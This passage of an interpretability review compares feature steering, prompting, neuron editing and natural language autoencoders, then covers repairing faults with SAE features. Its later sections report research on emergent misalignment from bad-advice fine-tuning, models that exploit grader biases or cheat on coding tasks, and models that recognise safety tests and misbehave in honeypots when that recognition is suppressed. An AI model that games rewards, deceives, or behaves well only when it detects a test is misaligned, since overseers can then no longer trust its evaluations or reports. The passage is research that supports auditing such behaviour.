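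For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of the ablation. They also made the same edits in the local replacement model and the original model. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long paths are less trustworthy than short ones. In the case studies, they typically tried each edit over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

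An explanation can get the overall structure of a computation right and still fail to predict exact outputs. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

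Groups of features are also easier to test than single ones. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating one feature of a cross-layer transcoder usually has no effect, because other features do the same thing. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when ablated alone. A method that ranked features by these ablations had to order the rest at random, and did worse than gradient-based methods for larger circuits.

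### What a graph leaves out

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves another part of the computation out of the graph. Haiku predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option but not how it identified that option. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer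 transcoders, cites later work on tracing attention through feature interactions.

A graph also shows only active features. If a model answers a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" feature, that feature won't appear unless the researcher already suspects its role and adds it.

Each graph covers one output on one prompt. The dot product **d**ₛ · **w**ₜ doesn't depend on the prompt, so one could try to map the general connections between features from the weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues found this hard, partly because many features that are never active together have large dot products. Graphs cover even less in image generation, where a graph in *DifFRACT* (2026) explains a single feature at one position and one generation step.

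Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas example is one of the successes. Since then, tracing has become easier to try. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several independent implementations, including the open library Circuit Tracer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images and text, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only the computation that differs between a base model and its reasoning version. Cost is still an obstacle for cross-layer transcoders, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls extremely expensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one on an H100 processor would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

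### When the replacement model takes a different route

Without the prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement model for Anthropic's 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model. The two figures aren't comparable, because Ameisen and colleagues measured the first on prompts they chose because the original model was less than 80 percent confident. Even a replacement model that always matched the original's output might compute it by different steps.

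*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post about a one-week research project, describes a transcoder that misses a step in a network's computation. The researchers built a tiny two-layer network by hand that takes four binary inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network's output perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features had memorised the input combinations and wrote the final answer directly. A graph of this transcoder would therefore show a single step instead of the network's two.

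The training objective encourages this. The sparsity penalty increases when another feature activates, but only slightly when an active feature writes to additional layers. In GPT-2, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer, had similar numbers of active features in every layer when the researchers trained them jointly under otherwise matched conditions. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2. The toy network is also an easy case for memorisation. A commenter on the post asked for a test on inputs other than the original 16, where a lookup table should give different answers from the real computation.

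If transcoders are commonly biased toward skipping steps, an attribution graph is more reliable about the steps it includes than about the steps it leaves out. The "Texas" step appeared in the Dallas graph despite this bias, and the swap to California confirmed the step in the original model. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because the transcoder could have produced it by compressing a longer path.

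## Do feature interventions change behaviour better than other methods?

If someone can say in advance what a model should write about, a plain instruction in the prompt works better than editing an SAE feature. The main evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Later studies have narrowed the gap, though by less than a reader would think from their headline results. The case for SAEs is stronger for concepts that nobody thought to look for, but newer methods now compete with them there too.

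### How AxBench scores a method

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. They took 500 concepts for each combination of model and layer from a public list of automatically written labels for SAE features. For every concept, the model answered ten ordinary requests while a steering method pushed it towards the concept. A good answer had to fulfil the request and include the concept.

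A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how well it included the concept (*c*), how well it followed the request (*r*) and how fluent it was (*u*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c}+\dfrac{1}{r}+\dfrac{1}{u}}$$

An answer's overall score is zero if any of its three ratings is zero, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept a lot. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the requests, and reported its score on the other half.

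Most of the rival methods learn from examples. Wu and colleagues gave them 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without, at a total cost of less than one cent. The SAE method takes the feature whose label is the concept and adds its decoder direction. These are the scores for the 9B model:

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction to include the concept before the request | 1.075 | 1.072 |
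| LoReFT | Learns a small edit to the activations and leaves the weights alone | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects the concept and steers towards it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Adds the decoder direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
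| SAE, feature chosen from examples | Adds the decoder direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | Adds a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting has two scores, although it doesn't act on a layer, because the two columns use different concepts.

The average SAE score of 0.191 means that at least 81 percent of the answers got a zero on at least one of the three ratings, because any answer without a zero scores at least 1. With prompting, at least 54 percent of the answers had no zeros.

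Difference-of-means vectors won 64 percent of head-to-head comparisons with SAE features at layer 20, but only 52 percent at layer 31. SAE features did better than linear probes, even though the probes had the advantage of labelled examples. Most steering vectors did badly on the benchmark, so these results give little reason to think that SAE directions are unusually bad for steering.

Choosing the feature from examples didn't improve steering either. Averaged over the four combinations of model and layer, the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This is more evidence that the feature that best detects a concept isn't necessarily the best one for making the model write about it.

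The benchmark takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, which helps SAEs because every concept has a feature that is supposed to match it. It also hurts them, because the labels are based on the text on which a feature fires, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are often shallow and tied to particular words. A feature with a wrong label fails the benchmark even if its direction steers well towards something else.

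Both models are also from 2024. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and almost 1.1 on the 9B model, while SAE scores hardly changed. Larger models follow instructions better, so the gap between prompting and SAEs is probably wider in current models.

### Better steering or fewer concepts?

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. They repeated its SAE experiment on the 9B model and dropped the features with low output scores, which measure how strongly a feature promotes its characteristic words.

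| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's own result, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as nearly a threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 20, rerunning the experiment without a filter raised the score by 0.10, and the strictest filter added another 0.25. At layer 31, the rerun added 0.25 and the filter added only 0.08. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

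Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher baseline comes from a different sample of requests or from an unstable judge. Either could have raised the other methods' scores too, but they copied those scores from AxBench instead of rerunning the methods. At layer 31, their filtered SAE scores 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.401. Their unfiltered SAE already scored 0.387, so most of the apparent gain on ReFT-r1 comes from the change in the baseline. They also write that filtered features reach 90.7 percent of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that percentage is relative to LoRA's score. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and filtered features reach 87 percent of its score.

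A more basic problem is that the filter doesn't raise the score of any concept that stays in the test. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filter usefully predicts which features will steer well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to steer with a concept it has removed.

The filter probably removes most of the concepts. In a random sample of features that Arad and colleagues used for another experiment, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent. If AxBench's features are similar, the stricter threshold of 0.1 would leave fewer than 40 percent of the concepts. Counting the removed concepts as failures would then lower the layer 20 score from 0.546 to less than 0.22, below the unfiltered score of 0.293.

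That count is harsh, since a user could search the dictionary for another feature that promotes the same concept. But the filter may also make the comparison with other methods unfair. Features with high output scores promote recognisable words, and concepts with recognisable words are probably easier for every method. A fair test would run prompting, ReFT-r1 and difference of means on only the concepts that pass the filter, with the same requests and the same judge.

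### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in a May 2026 reply that the labels were more to blame than the features. They replaced the automatic labels with topic tags from Stack Exchange forums and steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. With the tags from several forums, SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

Better tuning may account for some of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature, using 20 strengths and 20 requests, compared with 14 strengths and 10 requests in AxBench. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose it separately for each concept.

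The new labels also made the task easier. Prompting scores clearly rose too, and Jørgensen and Hansen think the model understood the simpler labels better. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many automatically generated descriptions of what a feature fires on. The LoRA score in their comparison comes from AxBench's original concepts, so it didn't benefit from the easier labels. LoRA might score higher if it were trained on the Stack Exchange topics.

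There is good evidence that part of the gain is real, though. Features chosen by the selection method steered better than random ones even when both kept their old automatic labels, so easier labels can't explain that difference. With the new labels, features also scored nearly as well as prompts on the concept rating. Prompts still scored higher overall, so the features must have done worse on fluency or on following the request.

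Jørgensen and Hansen's method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, which excludes any topic without a good feature. Like the filter, it measures how well SAEs steer towards the topics they capture best, rather than towards a topic that the user chooses.

The language model judge is a weak point in all these studies. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that got a concept rating of 0 even though they discussed the target topic or one close to it. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates gave somewhat higher ratings than the model on some of the scales. The trial showed no clear sign that the model's ratings were biased towards one steering method over another.

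They also question whether prompting is a fair rival, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. This matters to researchers who want to know whether an SAE finds good directions, though not to someone who just wants text about baseball. For those researchers, difference-of-means vectors are a better comparison, and the evidence is mixed. Difference-of-means vectors beat decoder directions in both AxBench and the earlier test of nine topics. But in the nine-topic test, SAE-TS, which builds vectors from measured effects on SAE features, did better than both on average.

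Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model. They consider it useful for checking whether a feature's label is right, but don't recommend it for products.

### Directions that nobody asked for

AxBench starts from a list of concepts, so it doesn't test what SAEs may do best, which is to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. To write a prompt or collect examples, someone has to know which concept they want. An SAE learns its directions without a list of concepts, and a researcher can look through them afterwards. Wu and colleagues accept this point and describe SAEs and supervised methods as complementary.

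Templeton and colleagues gave two arguments for using dictionary features. First, training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once, and finding a feature afterwards takes only a few well-chosen prompts. Second, a dictionary can reveal associations that the researchers would not have predicted. Their San Francisco and code-error features came from this kind of search.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether a few examples could replace the SAE. For several features, it computed a difference-of-means vector from the examples used to find the feature. None of the resulting directions could be interpreted from the texts that activated them. In most cases, adding the direction also failed to change Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour as expected, even where the SAE feature had succeeded.

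This result is compatible with AxBench, even though difference-of-means vectors beat SAE features there. An average over very few examples picks up everything else they happen to share, such as their topic or format, but much of this cancels out with 144 examples. Templeton and colleagues also picked their features by hand, while Wu and colleagues relied on automatic labels.

The comparison is still weak evidence because it rests on only seven examples and the researchers already had reason to think the SAE features were good. Templeton and colleagues limited their conclusion to cases with few examples.

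More recent work uses sparse autoencoder features to search for the unknown cause of a behaviour. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method for models that behave unexpectedly after fine-tuning. Researchers compare the model before and after fine-tuning, pick the features whose activations changed most, and steer with each to see which ones produce the behaviour. This lets them test parts of the change separately, whereas subtracting the two models' average activations would give a single direction that mixes everything the fine-tuning changed. Prompting has no obvious equivalent, because researchers don't yet know what to write in the prompt.

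### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

In March 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. The team had trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and hoped that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of request. Linear probes on the raw activations did better, including on the unfamiliar requests.

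The experiment tested reading rather than steering, so it isn't direct evidence about interventions. Together with AxBench, though, it makes a strong case that someone who can name a concept can detect it with a probe and produce it with a prompt, and that both methods work better than an SAE and take less compute. The main remaining reason to train an SAE is to discover unknown concepts. The team expected SAEs to remain useful for some purposes, and Google released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite of them, later in the same year.

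Commercial interest also seems to have faded. The AI company Goodfire offered a public interface for steering Llama 3 with SAE features. In February 2026, it announced in a note added to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it had deprecated the interface and the accompanying programming service. This is weak evidence about the method, since companies withdraw demonstrations for many reasons.

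### Editing neurons directly

Another objection to SAEs is that the model already has a dictionary of its own. If an MLP layer has *K* neurons, its output is

$$\mathbf{m} = a_1\mathbf{v}_1 + a_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \cdots + a_K\mathbf{v}_K$$

apart from a constant that some models add. Here *a*ₖ is the activation of neuron *k*, and **v**ₖ is its output vector, the fixed direction that the neuron writes into the residual stream. Setting the neuron to a value *c* therefore adds

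$$(c - a_k)\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

This is the formula for clamping an SAE feature, with the neuron's output vector in place of the decoder direction. The method requires no training and has no reconstruction error. Unlike an SAE feature, a neuron in many current models can have a negative activation, so the model itself sometimes adds the output vector and sometimes subtracts it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much it matters that neurons are polysemantic, which is the usual objection to using them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. A neuron may respond a little to many unrelated things, but these weak responses have little effect. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

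Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In another test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This second test is more demanding than those most SAE labels have passed, because a wrong description would harm the model's predictions.

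Small groups of neurons can also control behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement on the benchmark Marks and colleagues used for their feature circuits. It also finds small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and shows that steering them changes which capital the model names. It concludes that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so sparsity alone is no longer a reason to prefer an SAE.

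This evidence doesn't show that single neurons steer better than SAE features. The best direct comparison tests groups of neurons instead. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) looks for groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and treats each group as a feature. It uses semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of MLP activations as the product of two smaller tables. One records which neurons belong to each group, and the other records how active each group is on each input. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered better than both SAE features and difference-of-means vectors.

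Like an SAE, this method finds its directions without labels, which weakens the argument that SAEs are worth training because they discover concepts nobody specified. A plausible reason for its success is that it builds every feature from neurons, so the feature can only write in directions that the layer already uses, whereas an SAE on the residual stream learns its directions from scratch.

### Editing a written explanation

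Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that reconstruction is a substitute for checking descriptions directly, which nobody can do because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

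Descriptions of fewer than 500 tokens were enough to recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the percentage only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a private code.

Because the reconstructor turns text back into an activation, an edit to the text becomes an edit to the model. The researcher changes some words in the description, runs both versions through the reconstructor and subtracts the results:

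$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text})$$

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert}$$

*R* is the reconstructor, and α sets the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's length. The edit leaves the original activation in place, including whatever the description missed, as does SAE steering that keeps the reconstruction error. Unlike an SAE feature's direction, which is the same everywhere, the edit's direction comes from the particular activation and sentence.

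Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, using the carrot couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, and edited the activation at that position only. With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers write that they weren't trying to beat other steering methods.

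A vector made from the word "mouse" might only promote that word, so their second experiment is more informative. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt, and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model must have computed the consequence itself.

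A random vector is a weak baseline, though. One could also subtract the activations on a prompt that rewards even numbers from those on a prompt that penalises them, which requires only two prompts and no training. If this worked equally well, the result would show that the NLA's description was right, but not that the NLA is a better way to steer.

NLA descriptions also often contain false details, such as the name of a king the text doesn't mention, although the general theme is usually right. Editing a false detail changes a direction that may be unrelated to what the model was representing.

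Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on one task, an audit that involved no steering. An AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved strangely. The researchers had trained this version to exploit supposed biases in the model that graded its answers, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with an NLA could find the underlying cause even without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected these quirks.

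This result counts against SAEs where they should be strongest, since the agents were looking for something nobody had specified. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the NLA started as a copy of the strange model and so inherited what that model had learned, while the SAE was trained only on general text. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the strange model's own data. The layer also mattered, as NLAs from a later layer described individual quirks but not the cause.

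### Which methods have met on the same task

| Comparison | Same task? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, prompting, fine-tuning and difference of means | Yes, in Wu and colleagues | SAE features came last of these |
| Filtered SAE features and the same rivals | Only in part: Arad and colleagues copied the rivals' scores, which cover all concepts | At layer 20, above difference of means and below LoRA |
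| Features matched to forum tags, and prompting | Yes, in Jørgensen and Hansen | Prompting ahead |
| Features matched to forum tags, and LoRA | No, LoRA's score comes from other concepts | About equal |
| Hand-picked features and vectors from a few examples | Yes, in Templeton and colleagues, on seven examples | Features ahead in most cases |
| Groups of neurons, SAE features and difference of means | Yes, in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* | Groups of neurons ahead |
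| NLAs and SAEs | In an audit, not in steering | NLAs ahead |

Neither steering with single neurons nor steering with edited descriptions has been scored on AxBench. An NLA would be easy to test: one could add a sentence about the concept to each activation's description and steer with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the edited and original descriptions. This would show whether a direction computed for each context steers better than a fixed one, and whether either works nearly as well as putting the same sentence in the prompt.

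## Can a fault found with features be corrected with the same features?

A fault found with features can usually be corrected with the same features while the edit is running. In several published cases, researchers traced a fault to a feature and then weakened the fault by editing that feature or a related one. Lasting repairs are much rarer. The clearest example is in a small text classifier, where the edit itself served as the repair. In large models, researchers have mostly used edits to test a diagnosis, and have turned to further training or better evaluations for a remedy.

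### From diagnosis to control

Getting from a fault to a repair takes five steps:

1. Observe the fault and find a way to measure it, such as the share of answers that a grader marks as harmful.
2. Compare feature activations with and without the fault, for example in a model before and after the training that caused it.
3. Edit the features that differ most, one at a time, and see whether the fault grows or shrinks.
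4. Measure what else the edit changes.
5. Choose a lasting remedy, which may or may not be the edit.

One dictionary can serve both the second and the third step because its decoder is linear. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the average activation of feature *i* from *f̄*ᵢ to *f̄*ᵢ′. If the same SAE reads both models, the average rebuilt activation changes by

$$\sum_i (\bar f_i' - \bar f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

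Each term in this sum is a vector that represents part of what the training changed, and a researcher can subtract it. If a feature's average rises from 0.2 to 1.4, its term is 1.2 **d**ᵢ. Subtracting 1.2 **d**ᵢ from the fine-tuned model's activations undoes that part of the change on average and leaves the other terms unchanged.

This method can fail in several ways. The sum covers only what the SAE reconstructs, so if training adds something the dictionary lacks, the change ends up in the reconstruction error and no feature represents it. A feature may also become more active because of the fault without causing it. For example, a feature for insults would do so if the averages included the model's own insulting answers. The third step is meant to catch such features, but a feature that passes may still cause only part of the fault. It may also need such a strong edit that the model loses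 other abilities, as happened with the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini.

### A classifier that judged jobs by gender

Marks and colleagues used their sparse feature circuits in a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It is meant for classifiers that learn to rely on the wrong signal because the training data never separates it from the right one.

They built such a case from a collection of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could do equally well by learning the profession or the gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time.

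Unlike standard remedies, SHIFT doesn't need labelled examples that separate the two signals, such as male nurses. Marks and colleagues computed the circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's accuracy on the biased training set. For each feature, they read the texts that activate it most strongly and looked at the tokens whose probability changes most when it is ablated. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, including some that, in biographies of women, promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and, in one version, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

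| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

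In the gender column, 50 percent is ideal because the answers then carry no information about gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Concept bottleneck probing is a competing method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a list of named concepts.

Accuracy on professions rose by 27 points, so general damage from the ablation can't explain the result. Using gender still helped on the biased data, but the retrained classifier hardly returned to it, presumably because most of the features that carried it were gone. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used. Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them by their measured effect on gender accuracy, and better for the worst group.

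The test conditions favoured SHIFT. Marks and colleagues designed it to work when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, but here they knew the signal was gender when they inspected the features. They had only 67 features to read by hand, and a circuit in a large model may contain many more. The classifier also had to distinguish only two professions.

Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. An inspector might now be able to trim neurons too, given later findings about them by Tigges and colleagues and in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

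### A persona learned from bad advice

In early 2025, Betley and others found that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on code with security holes. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of several fields. One model, fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Models fine-tuned on correct advice in the same fields didn't become misaligned.

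Wang and colleagues measured the fault with 44 prompts and a grader that checked for malicious intent towards people and for the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They looked for its cause with an SAE with 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They had trained the SAE on a sample of the model's pre-training data because they hypothesized that the relevant concepts form before any fine-tuning.

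They compared each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, then adjusted the strength for the most promising ones so that at most 10 percent of the answers were incoherent. This left ten features. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, had the tenth-largest increase in activation. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by having it play a role. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire.

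Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues also found evidence that didn't depend on the SAE. When they used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for wrong answers, the models sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning.

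These results support a simple explanation. Pre-training teaches the model many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model then behaves like it on other subjects too.

The ten features were selected as the best of 1,000 on the same 44 prompts used to measure their effects, so those effects are probably somewhat inflated. But the features worked in several fine-tuned models, and the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fields tested.

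No single feature accounts for the whole fault. Steering with the toxic persona feature caused more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature caused factual errors. Each fine-tuned model misbehaved in a different mix of ways, and none matched the effects of any one feature. A repair that suppresses only the toxic persona feature may therefore leave other harms in place.

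### A repair that didn't need the feature

For a lasting remedy, Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent, which came from one ambiguous answer. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, with a final score of 0.5 percent.

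After 180 steps of repair, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original levels on a broader set of tests. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another field mainly stops misbehaviour from spreading and does less to remove the original misbehaviour.

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers doesn't require an SAE. The features helped explain the fault, and they might also give early warning of it. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active once 5 percent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score didn't rise until 25 percent of the data was bad for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming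 tasks. That model's misalignment score on the 44 prompts was zero, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They already knew the fault, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that an SAE trained earlier still fitted the model. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Examples of the fault are therefore needed to test features, but not always to find them.

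### Restoring what the training suppressed

The original study looked at features that rose, while OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) uses the same SAE to look at the 1,000 that fell most. The feature that fell most is especially active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply and on web pages with instructions and explanations. Steering towards this "assistant persona" feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. The edit was large, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and the misalignment and incoherence measures don't show whether it reduced the models' knowledge or reasoning.

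Many of the best features for repair hardly made the original model misaligned when suppressed, whereas the misaligned persona features could both cause misalignment and repair it. OpenAI interprets this as a difference between features that drive the fault and features that protect against it. The best feature to edit in a repair may therefore be one that cannot reproduce the fault. A search limited to features whose activation rose would have missed the assistant persona.

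The main findings have held up in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. The training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62 percent, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates.

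Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This suggests that the fault could be corrected earlier, by changing the pre-training data. To show that this works, someone would have to train a model without those documents and then expose it to the same bad advice.

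### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

A new model may behave well in a safety audit because it recognises that it is being tested, and its good behaviour may then not carry over to real use. Developers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They can count how often a model mentions being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also suppress the model's internal representations of being tested to see how much these affect its behaviour.

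Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports such an experiment with both SAE features and other vectors. The researchers compared an early training snapshot of the model with the final one on several misalignment tests, and features related to fake or fictional content were among those that had risen most. The researchers selected four features from this comparison, including "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text", and found six more by other means. They also made four contrastive vectors, each by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

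They then steered against each of the 14 vectors at every token. The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, which appear to give the model a chance to misbehave unnoticed, for instance by deleting evidence. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against each of the 14 vectors made it mention testing less often. Some of the vectors also made it misbehave when steered against, in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, though most misbehavior rates were between 0 and 5 percent. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of cases without steering.

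As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features, using vectors of the same length as those for the chosen features. This reduced mentions of testing less than steering against the chosen features did, and it caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the results. The control is weaker for the contrastive vectors because their lengths varied. The highest rate may be partly luck, because it is the largest of 14 results on only 100 prompts.

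The effect depended on the test:

| Test | Mentions being tested, no edit | Misbehaviour, no edit | Misbehaviour with edits |
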